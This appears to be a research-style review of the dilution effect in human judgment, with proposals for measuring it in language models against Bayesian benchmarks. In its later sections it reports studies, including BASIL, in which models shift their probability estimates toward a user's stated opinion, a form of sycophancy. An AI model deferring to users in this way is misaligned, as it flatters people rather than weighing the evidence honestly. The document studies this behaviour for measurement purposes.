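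People can be held accountable for how they reach a judgment (process accountability) or for how well it turns out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that process accountability tends to work better in laboratory studies. For example, it has led people to search for information more thoroughly and to make better-calibrated probability judgments. In a 1986 experiment, by contrast, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow a simple rule the experimenters had given them, and tried to find something better.

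The literature can look contradictory when writers don't specify the type of accountability. Patil and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw as evidence that process accountability makes people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, while the National Academies cite the same study as evidence that accountability can make them more likely to.

Process accountability also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) reports three studies in which it improved judgment more than outcome accountability did when the right answer was a weighted sum of separate pieces of information, but not when people had to judge a case as a whole. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) note that people who must justify their process often consider more relevant information but are also more likely to consider irrelevant information, a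 problem closer to dilution. In their own experiments, reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, having to justify judgments on randomly selected trials made participants less confident on those trials but changed nothing else.

Tetlock and Boettger's participants learned before seeing the evidence that they would be interviewed about how they used it, and they did not know the interviewers' opinions. Patil and colleagues class this interview as process accountability. Accountability of this kind usually encourages careful, even-handed thinking, but dilution still grew. Careful thinking helps when people would otherwise consider too little, but it may also lead them to give weight to irrelevant details.

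Patil and colleagues add that small changes in wording can turn a friendly request for an explanation into a demand, which may change how people respond. This is another reason to be careful about applying the laboratory results to offices or to prompts for language models.

### Accountability among auditors

Auditors routinely justify their judgments to superiors and encounter a lot of irrelevant information about their clients. In 1992 Hackenbrack found that such information made their judgments of fraud risk less extreme. Two 1997 studies tested whether accountability strengthens this effect, and neither found that it did.

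Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, asked auditors to estimate the risk of fraud in six cases. According to Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, some auditors expected their answers to remain anonymous, while others were told they might have to defend them to a panel of experienced auditors. Irrelevant information lowered the estimates in both groups. The accountable auditors gave higher risk estimates overall but did not show more dilution.

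Perry takes these higher estimates to mean that accountability worked against dilution, but accountability could raise every estimate without reducing the influence of irrelevant information. For example, anonymous auditors might put the risk of fraud at 60% from the relevant facts alone and at 50% with irrelevant ones added, while accountable auditors say 70% and 60%. Accountability would have made the auditors more cautious about fraud, but the irrelevant facts would still lower the estimate by ten points.

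Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing*, asked auditors to judge the risk of errors in the amounts that customers owed a client. Auditors first judged eight short cases that contained only relevant information. They then judged a long case that repeated the relevant facts from one of the short cases and added irrelevant ones. Glover expected accountability to increase dilution and time pressure to reduce it. Accountability had no significant effect, but auditors with less time diluted their judgments less.

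Glover attributes the time-pressure result to auditors filtering out irrelevant information when they are in a hurry. This fits Tetlock and Boettger's account well, because useless facts are less likely to influence people who look at fewer facts. But hurrying people is a risky remedy because they may skip useful facts too. Perry reviews several studies in which time pressure made auditors less effective at other tasks.

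Auditors may have responded differently from students because they may think about how they would defend a judgment even when an experimenter promises anonymity, so telling them that their work will be reviewed would change little. The study designs may also explain the difference. In both 1997 studies, the same auditors judged cases with and without the irrelevant information, and they may have tried to be consistent when they saw the same facts again, whereas Tetlock and Boettger compared different people. However, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability did affect how often internal auditors diluted their judgments and by how much.

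Experience may protect auditors from dilution better than accountability does. Shelton found in 1999 that irrelevant information diluted less experienced auditors' judgments about whether a company could stay in business, but did not significantly change those of managers and partners. Experience may not be the whole reason, since firms may also promote people who were less distractible to begin with.

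In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood found that a checklist made dilution worse, even though checklists would seem an easier way to direct attention to the right facts. She asked 140 auditors, with about three years' experience on average, to assess the risk of fraud at an imaginary textbook publisher. Some had a list of warning signs to work through. Irrelevant information lowered their estimates more than it lowered those of auditors without a list.

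Wood argues that a list of warning signs amounts to a description of a typical fraudulent company. Auditors who compare a client with it may count every fact that does not match as a sign of honesty, including irrelevant ones such as which paid holidays the client gives its staff. This is the similarity explanation of dilution, with the list serving as the stereotype. Official guidance has not clearly helped either. Perry showed some of 149 accounting professionals excerpts from the relevant auditing standards and found no consistent reduction in dilution.

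### Removing details and considering the opposite

Telling people to distinguish useful from useless information did not reduce dilution in three experiments with 259 participants, reported in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004). Dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the useless items before making their judgment.

A fact can apparently affect people's judgment even when they know it is useless. Kemmelmeier takes the result as support for the idea that useless details change a person's impression of the case, because a detail can still affect that impression after someone has labeled it useless. One person could remove irrelevant material from a file before another person judges it, but this depends on choosing correctly what to remove, and the first person could take out something that matters.

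Another experiment from 2004 compared how different goals affected dilution. Participants read useful information either alone or with useless details. Some aimed to consider the opposite, that is, how the contrary conclusion could be true. Others prepared to explain their judgment to other people, tried to be unbiased, or had one of two goals that gave them a personal stake in the judgment. A final group had no special goal. Only considering the opposite eliminated dilution. Preparing to explain the judgment did not, which is further evidence against accountability as a cure, though it does not show that accountability made dilution worse.

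The researchers suggest that considering the opposite strengthens a weakened judgment because it gives people a contrasting case to compare with the real one. Someone who has just imagined how a hard-working student could fail may notice how little the actual student resembles the imagined one, and return to a more confident prediction.

The gap between judgments with and without useless details can close because either judgment changes. In the earlier example based on Sanborn and colleagues' results, the estimate of 0.85 from the study hours alone was too high, and the estimate of 0.75 after the tennis detail was added was correct. Considering the opposite would improve accuracy there if it lowered the first estimate, but would introduce an error if it raised the second. A test of the remedy therefore needs a task with a known right answer.

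The form of the question also affects dilution. In *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) asked auditors to judge risk from relevant facts, then again after seeing irrelevant ones. Some auditors answered with probabilities and others with frequencies, such as the number of companies out of 1,000 that would turn out to be fraudulent. Those who used frequencies showed less dilution, especially when the irrelevant facts were favorable to the client.

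An improvement there is useful because a dishonest client has good reason to supply favorable but irrelevant facts. Eilifsen and colleagues suggest that frequencies simplify the reasoning and leave people more attention for screening out irrelevant information. Some dilution still remained.

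## When it is reasonable to react to an irrelevant detail

Anyone who looks for a remedy for dilution assumes that it is an error. Tetlock and Boettger assumed this for most of their 1989 paper, but at the end they defended their participants. They argued that an experiment is a little like a conversation, in which people can reasonably expect what they hear to be relevant. If the researchers thought tennis worth mentioning, a "good Bayesian" would think it likely that tennis matters.

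### The relevance assumption

The defense rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 description of conversation as governed by rules, or maxims, such as telling the truth, giving as much information as the listener needs, and staying relevant. *Context, Content, and the Occasional Costs of Implicature Computation* proposes that listeners assume a speaker is following these maxims unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The assumption that matters for dilution is that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant to the question.

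In the student example, the argument is that tennis probably matters because the user mentioned it, and speakers normally mention what matters to the question.

The first premise is a good rule for everyday talk. Tetlock and Boettger point out that people treat disjointed rambling as a sign of mental illness. But the rule works only if the speaker knows what matters, which is hard to check in a laboratory. As *The informative functions of research procedures* notes, participants bring everyday conversational rules to an experiment but can rarely ask the experimenter what something means. Tetlock and Boettger told their participants that they might or might not find the information useful. This should have made participants a little less likely to assume that every detail mattered, but they could still suppose that the researchers had picked each one for a purpose.

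For the second premise to support the argument, someone must have chosen to include the detail because of the question. If a school form has a box for hobbies, the tennis appears in the student's file whether or not anyone thinks it affects her grades.

Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a listener can know that tennis is relevant without knowing whether it should raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the listener thinks tennis is equally likely to be twice as common among students in the upper half of the class (40% against 20%) or twice as common in the lower half. The chance that a student plays tennis then averages 30% in either half, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate based on 31 hours of study should stay at 0.75. A listener who instead averaged the estimates for the two possibilities (0.86 and 0.60) would get 0.73, so even this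 mistake lowers the estimate only slightly.

To justify a larger shift, the listener has to learn something from the speaker's choice. A remark carries two pieces of information, the fact itself and the speaker's decision to mention it, and their likelihood ratios multiply:

ratio for the remark = ratio for the fact × ratio for the decision to mention it

If the fact holds, the second ratio is the probability that the speaker would mention it if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that they would mention it if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the user has some idea of how the student is doing. They would mention her tennis 20% of the time if she were heading for the upper half and 30% of the time if she were heading for the lower half, perhaps to explain her disappointing results. Tennis itself still has a ratio of 1, but the decision to mention it has a ratio of 0.2/0.3,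 or two thirds. The odds that she is heading for the upper half therefore fall from 3 to 2, and the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

This pull is in one direction, so it would also lower the estimate for a student who studies 3 hours a week. Moving both estimates towards the middle is justified only if the speaker's choice to mention the detail means different things in the two cases. It can, because people sometimes add a fact to correct the impression left by the last one. "She studies 31 hours a week, but she does play tennis" suggests that the speaker doesn't want the listener to think she only works. "She studies 3 hours a week, but she does play tennis" suggests that she isn't simply lazy. A listener who treats every added detail as this kind of correction, even when the speaker doesn't say "but", will dilute, and in some conversations that is reasonable.

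### Telling people that the details may not matter

If people dilute because they assume the information they are given is relevant, they should stop when an experimenter gives them a reason not to assume this. Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger tested this in 1996. They varied whether participants had reason to think the information had been selected for its relevance, and whether participants expected to justify their predictions. Those who expected to justify their predictions diluted when they could assume the information was relevant, but not when the experimenters had told them it was selected at random.

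Expecting an interview may have made people in the 1989 study take the relevance assumption more seriously. If so, they were reasoning hard from a false premise that the experimenters had given them. Accountability need not make dilution worse when people know that the details are arbitrary, but people with a real case file are seldom told this so clearly.

In a 2011 online exchange with Igou, in *Judgments and decisions based on attempts to disambiguate the given information*, the psychologist Hugo Mercier suggested why the notice might work. He thought that people use nondiagnostic information because they find it hard to justify ignoring it, and that random selection gives them a justification. He doubted that the notice affects how people understand the sentences, since they still have to understand all of them to find the useful ones. On his view, people who expect to defend their judgment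 would find it hardest to ignore the information and benefit most from having a justification, which fits both of Tetlock's experiments. Igou thought that inferences about relevance are mostly automatic, and that the notice leads people to interpret the situation differently.

In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), Igou and Bless asked participants to judge a product from favorable or unfavorable information, with or without useless details. Before reading the sales scenario, half of the participants learned that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The researchers observed dilution from the useless details only among participants who had not received this warning.

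Participants were warned that some of the facts might not matter but weren't told which ones, so they may also have given less weight to the useful facts. If so, judgments based on useful facts alone would become more moderate, and the gap that defines dilution would shrink without anyone getting better at ignoring useless details.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalyzed Igou and Bless's data and found at best weak support for their explanation. He found none in his own experiment with 224 people, and he concluded from a meta-analysis of the available studies that dilution occurs whether or not conversational norms apply. In his experiment, only people with a high "personal need for structure" (a liking for order and clear-cut situations) diluted their judgments. He took this to support the view that useless details change people's impression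 of the case.

He also argued that dilution occurs outside the laboratory, often where no particular person supplied the irrelevant information. In an audit, the client supplying it may even be trying to deceive. Auditors then have little reason to assume that the information is relevant, yet irrelevant facts still dilute their judgments.

Igou defended the 2005 study in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and pointed to limits in the motivational part of Kemmelmeier's account. Kemmelmeier rejected the objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?* (2007), but conceded that Igou had raised an open question about how people's motivation to think about the information affects dilution.

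Kemmelmeier's argument is the stronger one in this exchange because he added new data and a meta-analysis to his criticism. His evidence counts against conversation as the general basis of dilution, though conversation may still contribute in some settings. His finding about need for structure comes from a subgroup in one experiment and is weak evidence until it is replicated. Tasks with known probabilities give stronger evidence that the relevance assumption is not the whole explanation. In the urn version of the Siena experiment, nobody had chosen to mention a white ball, yet the resetting rule best described about a fifth of the participants.

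### Witnesses instead of experimenters

Rather than warn participants about the details, Madsen and colleagues had witnesses present them to a simulated jury, so that participants would have less reason to think the experimenter considered the details important. Average belief in guilt rose from 58.97 to 66.32 after the incriminating testimony alone, but fell from 62.68 to 61.29 when useless testimony was added. They concluded that dilution does not have a conversational basis.

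Their design doesn't fully remove the presumption of relevance, though. Witnesses testify because somebody calls them, so a juror can reasonably wonder why one was called to talk about trousers. Participants also knew that they were reading a much shortened version of the case, which makes any detail left in look important.

The useless testimony also came from the unreliable witness, a young drug addict with a paranoid disorder, so the slight fall could be a reaction to her rather than to what she said. Comparing these participants with those who read the same statements without named witnesses doesn't show which explanation is right, because including witnesses made no statistically significant difference to how much beliefs changed.

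In the second study, dilution appeared only when the unreliable witness gave the useless statement. But participants rated what a juror would believe, not what they believed themselves. Everyone read both statements and rated the case with and without the useless one, so the difference measures people's theories about jurors, which may not match what jurors do.

Of the 30 people who left written comments after the reliable witness described the threats, 11 expected the useless testimony to make no difference and 13 expected it to matter. One of the 13 thought that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone whose testimony "doesn't seem substantive". A juror who reacted this way would be judging the strength of the prosecution's case by its choice of witness. That is a fairly good reason for dilution, and it is a conversational one, even though the study was designed to reduce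 the influence of conversation.

### Damned by faint praise

The same reasoning explains why a compliment can do harm. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, argue that weak praise lowers listeners' opinion of someone because listeners notice what the speaker left out. If a mathematics teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree and writes only that he is punctual, the reader will wonder why the teacher didn't mention his mathematical ability.

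Suppose an admissions officer thinks, before reading the letter, that the pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Punctuality is as common among strong pupils as weak ones, and teachers are equally willing to mention it for both, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1. But this teacher would leave out mathematical ability in 10% of letters for strong pupils and 60% of letters for weak ones, so the omission has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.60, or one sixth. The odds that the pupil is strong fall from 1 to one sixth, and the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.14.

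Now suppose the letter comes from a tutor who meets the pupil once a term and knows nothing about his mathematics. The tutor would leave out the pupil's mathematical ability in 90% of letters whether the pupil was strong or weak. The omission has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.50, so the sentence about punctuality, which was strong evidence from the other writer, is no evidence here.

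In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) asked 95 undergraduates to rate from 0 to 100 whether a university should accept a fictional applicant called James to study mathematics. The students then read that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Ratings fell by a statistically significant amount when this sentence came from his mathematics teacher, but not when it came from a tutor who rarely saw him. The difference between the two groups is less certain, because it was significant only on a test that assumed its direction in advance.

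The researchers also asked participants how likely the referee would be to stay silent if James was strong and if he was weak. Of the 62 who answered after reading only the weak praise, 58 thought silence more likely if he was weak. About half of the 62 had the uninformed tutor as their referee, so most of the tutor group held beliefs that predict at least some faint-praise effect. But the group showed no reliable effect, so the theory predicts the broad pattern of who is affected better than the details.

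A third group read a glowing account of James's mathematical ability from his teacher before the sentence about punctuality, and their ratings rose after the second sentence. This order is closest to the classic dilution experiment, in which a weak or useless detail accompanies a strong fact, but the result was the opposite of dilution. It also contradicts averaging, which predicts that a weak compliment will lower a high average. Because the teacher had already praised James's mathematics, readers had no reason to suspect that the teacher was avoiding the subject.

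Faint praise therefore only partly justifies dilution. It applies when the speaker seems to be withholding something better. If a tutor reports a student's study hours and tennis but not last year's grades, a reader might suspect the tutor of withholding the grades, since a tutor with room to mention tennis had room to mention them. But that suspicion would lower the reader's estimate of any student, hard-working or idle, whereas dilution would raise the estimate of an idle one. The two effects can also conflict in an audit. A client who answers questions about fraud with a list of staff holidays ought to make the auditor more suspicious, but in the experiments irrelevant facts usually made auditors less suspicious.

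Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the role of expectations in a game with no reference letters or legal stories. Five hidden sticks measured between 1 and 9 inches each. A contestant who could see them all would win a reward if a judge decided that their average length was above 5 inches, and could show the judge only one. A 6-inch stick, taken at face value, is weak evidence for a high average. But if the contestant always shows the longest stick, the other four are no longer than 6 inches, and the average is probably below 5. (Other participants faced a contestant who wanted the judge to decide that the sticks were short, with the lengths reversed.)

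Each of the 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show, then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected the strongest evidence. When these people saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, which was reasonable given what they expected. The other participants averaged 50.1, so for them the weak evidence neither backfired nor helped. Participants brought their own expectations to the game, so those who expected strong evidence may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they think.

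Weak evidence for a claim can also make people believe it less for worse reasons. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) describes a study by Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman in which people judged how likely the Republicans were to win the US House of Representatives in 2010. People given no further information gave an average rating of 64.8 out of 100. Those who read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate gave an average of 56.3, although a separate group agreed that the endorsement slightly favored a Republican win. Fernbach and colleagues think that people concentrated on the one cause they had read about and forgot the others. Their participants might instead have assumed that the endorsement was the best evidence available, as in the stick game. The ratings alone don't show whether people made a sensible inference about the source or failed to consider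 other causes.

### When the speaker doesn't know what matters

Chatbot users often don't fit Grice's picture of a speaker. People ask for help with a rash, a contract or a noisy engine because they don't understand it, so they can't reliably select the facts that bear on it. It is sensible for them to mention everything that might matter and let the expert sort through it. They are still being cooperative, but the fact that they mentioned a detail is only weak evidence that it is relevant.

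Even experts misjudge what their audience needs. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, found that prominent explanations on the American Diabetes Association's website broke Grice's maxims and impaired readers' performance on a test of diabetes knowledge. If professional educators can unintentionally mislead readers with true information, a worried patient describing symptoms will do so more often.

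The faint-praise inference has even stricter conditions. The speaker must know the important facts and want to share them if they are favorable. Some users meet both conditions. If the owner of a used car asks what price to advertise it at and mentions only the new floor mats, it is reasonable to guess that the engine is in poor condition. A buyer looking at the same advertisement probably knows nothing about the engine, so a model should infer nothing from the buyer's silence about it. A model should therefore react differently to the same sentence about floor mats depending on who wrote it, but a chatbot often has to guess whether the user is the seller or the buyer.

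Unlike the participants in a laboratory study, a chatbot can ask about a detail that seems irrelevant. If a user describes a student's study hours and adds that she plays tennis, the model can give its estimate and ask whether the tennis takes time from her work. Asking is quick, and it means the model doesn't have to infer from a single remark why the user mentioned tennis.

### Details that really are irrelevant

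A fair test of dilution must remove these good reasons for reacting. One way is to make the detail irrelevant by design, as in the bead and urn tasks, where everyone knows the probabilities and no speaker decides what to reveal. The Siena experiment did the same with a story.

Another way is to state how the details were chosen. Suppose the instructions explain that a computer drew three facts at random from a long questionnaire about the student. Random selection makes the likelihood ratio for the decision to mention a fact equal to 1, but it doesn't change the ratio for the fact itself, so her study hours are still diagnostic if the computer draws them. A warning that some information "might not be relevant" is not enough, because people have to guess which facts it covers. For a detail whose true likelihood ratio nobody knows, such as playing tennis, the instructions would also have to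 state that playing tennis is equally common in both halves of the class among students with the same study hours. A judge who understands all this and still lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.65 has made an error, because the relevance assumption no longer justifies the change.

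## How to measure a model's reaction against Bayesian updating

A language model can make the same error. If the instructions make a detail irrelevant and the model's estimate still moves, the shift violates Bayes' rule. But users rarely supply such instructions, and nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of most details they mention. A researcher can still check whether the model's answer is consistent with its other answers.

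### An external and an internal benchmark

To set an external benchmark, the experimenter tells the model how often each piece of evidence appears when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, then calculates the correct answer with Bayes' rule. Any other answer is a mistake, even if it fits what the model learned about tennis players in training. The Siena theft experiment used this method with people.

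Stating the figures can turn a judgment into an arithmetic problem. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave six model configurations problems about tests for a condition. In one version, 10% of people have the condition, and the test detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. All six configurations, from the small open model Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did so well in preliminary trials that Jhang dropped the planned hypothesis tests for these problems. A model could likewise pass an external test of dilution by multiplying the stated figures, but still dilute when a user describes a student without any figures.

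An internal benchmark uses the model's own probabilities, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the true likelihood ratio. The experimenter asks the model, in separate conversations, how probable the detail would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false, and then checks whether the model's estimate of the hypothesis's probability changes as those two answers imply.

Suppose a model gives the student a 0.75 probability of finishing in the upper half based on her study hours, and 0.65 once the prompt adds that she plays tennis. When prompted separately, it estimates that among students who study 31 hours a week, 30% play tennis in both the upper and lower halves. Those estimates imply that the probability should have stayed at 0.75, so the model is inconsistent. Now suppose it estimates 25% for the upper half and 40% for the lower half. The likelihood ratio is 0.625, the odds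 fall from 3 to about 1.9, and the probability falls to 0.65. The model is now consistent, because its estimates make tennis evidence of a lower finish. It may be wrong about how many students in each half play tennis, but it combines the evidence correctly.

Both questions have to mention the study hours, because the likelihood ratio of the tennis depends on what the model already knows.

Consistency is a weaker standard than accuracy. A model's figures could imply that tennis players nearly always fail, and it would still get a perfect score if it lowered every estimate to match. The method is also sensitive to rounding when details are rare. If a model's figures for an unusual hobby are 1.4% and 1.6%, the ratio is 0.875, but rounding them to 1% and 2% makes it 0.5. Fairly common details are safer, and it helps to test the same details both with and without stated figures, so that each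 benchmark compensates for the other's weaknesses.

### BASIL

BASIL (Atwell et al., 2025, later revised) is an internal benchmark for distinguishing deference to a user from a response to evidence.

One of their moral problems concerns Anna, who skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away. The outcome X is that her action is moral, and the evidence E might be that she supports three children and can't take more days off work. For each problem they ask the model for five probabilities:

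- the prior, P(X)
- the probability of the evidence, P(E)
- the likelihood, P(E if X is true)
- the alternative likelihood, P(E if X is false)
- the posterior, P(X given E)

The prior and the two likelihoods imply a posterior of their own:

implied posterior = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the evidence, P(E), but the calculation doesn't use the model's direct answer for it. The model's Bayesian error is the gap between the posterior implied by the calculation and the one the model states. Atwell and colleagues summarize this error over many problems as a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

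The experiment elicits the model's posterior under three conditions. In the first, nobody offers an opinion. In the second, the prompt says that a third party with a randomly chosen first name believes X is true because of E. In the third, "I" replaces the name, so the user holds the same belief for the same reason. The change in log odds from one condition to the next measures how much each opinion shifts the model's posterior.

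The problems cover three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether a behavior is socially acceptable. In the last task, the evidence is the country where the behavior takes place. A GPT-5 model wrote the evidence for the other two tasks, and two annotators checked 100 examples. On average, they approved 77% of the evidence about conversations and 92% of the evidence about morals.

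The table gives the results when the model states a single percentage. Positive shifts are towards the opinion.

| Model | Total shift in log odds | From no opinion to third party | From third party to user | Bayesian error with no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.293 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.454 |
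| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.257 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.197 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.269 |

GPT-4o-mini's total shift of 0.398 would move an estimate from 0.50 to about 0.60. Most of that shift, 0.323, appears even when a third party holds the opinion. A study that compared only the first and last conditions would have attributed the whole shift to the user. That would have been correct for Llama 3.2 3B, because a third party's opinion moved it slightly in the wrong direction and its entire shift came from the opinion being the user's. The extra shift when the user holds the opinion is statistically significant in all six models, though these models are small or, as of late 2026, fairly old.

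The difference between the no-opinion and third-party conditions is harder to interpret than the difference between the third-party and user conditions. The no-opinion prompt introduces the evidence with "Suppose we know that the following happens". The other two prompts drop "Suppose we know", so the evidence becomes a reason somebody gives rather than a fact the model must accept. A model might therefore move towards the opinion and also trust the evidence less. Comparing the third-party and user prompts avoids this problem because they differ only in who holds the belief. But Atwell and colleagues point out that a user who quotes only one person's view may seem to share it, so the third-party condition may already include some deference to the user.

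With no opinion in the prompt, the models' stated posteriors typically differed from their own implied posteriors by 20 to 45 percentage points (last column). Adding the user's opinion changed the average error only slightly, and for GPT-4o-mini the error fell from 0.197 to 0.184.

To explain such falls, Atwell and colleagues looked at cases where the user's opinion had raised the estimate. In GPT-4o-mini, the opinion increased the error by 0.097 when the estimate was already above the implied posterior and reduced it by 0.104 when the estimate was below. This is mostly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high moves it further from the target. But it means that a smaller error doesn't prove better reasoning, because the opinion may just have raised the estimate of a model that had updated too little.

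Some problems yield no useful benchmark. About 6% of the implied posteriors were undefined because the model's answers gave the evidence a probability of zero, and about another 17% were exactly 0 or 1.

Atwell and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, calibration, adjusts a model's priors to match how often the outcomes occur. Adjusting the priors alone increased the Bayesian error, because it changed the implied posterior but not the stated one. When they also multiplied the odds of the stated posterior by the same factor as the odds of the prior, the error fell significantly.

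That fall is weaker evidence about the model's reasoning than it seems, because the method multiplies the stated and implied odds by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose a model states 0.75 where its other answers imply 0.60. The stated odds are 3 and the implied odds are 1.5. If calibration multiplies both by 9, the probabilities become 0.96 and 0.93, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3, but the stated odds are still twice the implied odds. For the same reason, calibration barely changed the shifts in log odds (GPT-4o-mini's total went from 0.398 to 0.402).

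The second remedy was further training, tested on Llama 3.2 1B with two methods. BayesSFT took 600 of the model's most consistent answers from the no-opinion condition and trained the model to give them in all three conditions. BayesDPO showed the model pairs of answers and rewarded the one closer to the implied posterior. Both significantly reduced the Bayesian error.

Their effect on deference was more mixed. BayesSFT cut the extra shift for the user from 1.163 to 0.120, but raised the shift for a third party from near zero to 0.657. The total shift fell by a third, to 0.776. When the researchers averaged five answers per question instead of taking one, BayesSFT raised the total from 0.505 to 0.774. BayesDPO reduced the total on both measures, to 0.696 with single answers and 0.344 with averaged ones.

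BASIL tests opinions, not irrelevant facts. Every opinion in it favors an outcome, and the evidence beside it is supposed to favor the same outcome, so the benchmark includes no information that should leave the estimate unchanged. With small changes, its method would also work for the tennis example. The experimenter would ask for the likelihood of the tennis under each outcome, given the study hours, and vary who mentions the tennis.

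### The share of evidence lost

Dilution also needs a measure of its own, and the Siena task gives convenient numbers for one. Each informative clue there has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Suppose a model has read three more clues against the first suspect than against the second. The odds that the first suspect is guilty are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, a probability of 0.77 and log odds of 1.22. The model answers 0.77, reads a useless clue, and answers 0.65, which is log odds of 0.62. The share of the evidence it has lost is:

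share lost = (log odds before − log odds after) / (log odds before − log odds at the start)

The suspects were equally likely at the start, so the starting log odds are 0 and the share lost is (1.22 − 0.62) / 1.22, or about 49%. The useless clue cancelled about as much evidence as one and a half good clues provide. A share of 0% means no dilution, and 100% means the model returned to 0.5. A negative share means the useless clue strengthened the judgment.

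The same drop from 0.77 to 0.65 could also come from a directional pull or random noise. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter needs the mirror case, in which three net clues point away from the first suspect, and ideally a case with no net evidence. The table shows what the model would answer after the useless clue if each cause acted alone.

| Net evidence about the first suspect | Correct answer | Dilution | Pull towards innocence | Noise, averaged over many answers |
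|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three clues against | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Three clues in favor | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Real models may combine the causes. Suppose a model's probability drops from 0.77 to 0.65 in the first case but stays at 0.23 in the last. Its log odds have changed by −0.60 in the first case and 0 in the last. The pull is the average of the two changes, −0.30, and the dilution is half the difference between them, 0.30. This split assumes that the detail pulls equally hard in both cases, which would not be true of the engineer's calculator watch.

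Noise can be large enough to matter. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave each model some prompts twice. When asked for a single probability, the two answers differed on average by 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B, another small open model, but by only 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If Qwen's answers are normally distributed, the difference between two single answers has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a drop from 0.77 to 0.65 in one conversation could easily be noise. With 20 answers to each version, the standard error of the difference falls to under 3 points, and a 12-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

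Noise can also look like dilution. A researcher who selects the cases where a model's first answer was most extreme will pick some that were extreme by chance. Its next answers on those cases will tend to be more moderate even if the useless clue has no effect. Collecting new baseline answers after choosing the cases avoids the problem.

Averaging a model's answers can hide resets, in which the model discards all its evidence, just as averaging across a group of people can. A model that sometimes resets can have the same average answer as one that always discards some of its evidence. The two may need different fixes, and telling them apart requires the full distribution of answers.

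The share lost also doesn't measure accuracy. If a model overreacts to the useful clues, as Sanborn and colleagues' participants did, some loss can bring it closer to the correct answer. A study should therefore report both the share lost and the model's distance from the correct answer before and after adding the irrelevant clues.

### A full experiment

A thorough test starts with selecting the details. Human raters can screen them with something like the 80% rule from the grade experiments, and the model's own likelihoods are a second check. Some details should fit a strong student, some a weak one, and some neither.

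Each detail then goes into descriptions of a student who studies 31 hours a week and one who studies 3, and the descriptions end in four different ways.

| Ending | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Baseline |
| Useless detail | "She plays tennis three or four times a month." | The effect under test |
| Filler of equal length | "The student's description appears in the short paragraph above." | Effect of extra text |
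| No-information message | "There is no new information about this student." | Effect of an empty update |

The filler matters because a longer prompt might change an answer regardless of its content. The no-information message matters most when the detail arrives in a second turn, after the model has answered, because being asked again could suggest that the first answer was wrong, much as "Are you sure?" does. People in the Siena experiment often revised their estimates slightly after a no-information message. If a model loses 49% of its evidence after the tennis detail and 15% after a no-information message, only the remaining 34 percentage points are due to the tennis detail.

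A test can use one turn or two. Two turns are closer to how people use chatbots, but the model can then see its earlier answer and may stick to it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) planted a position in a prompt and presented it as either the model's own past judgment or a third party's suggestion. GPT-4o adopted the position 90% of the time when it was labeled its own and 29% of the time when it was labeled a suggestion. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5 showed similar gaps, while five newer models showed much smaller ones. Starting a new conversation for each version removes this influence. A two-turn version can then test whether seeing the earlier answer hides dilution in real use.

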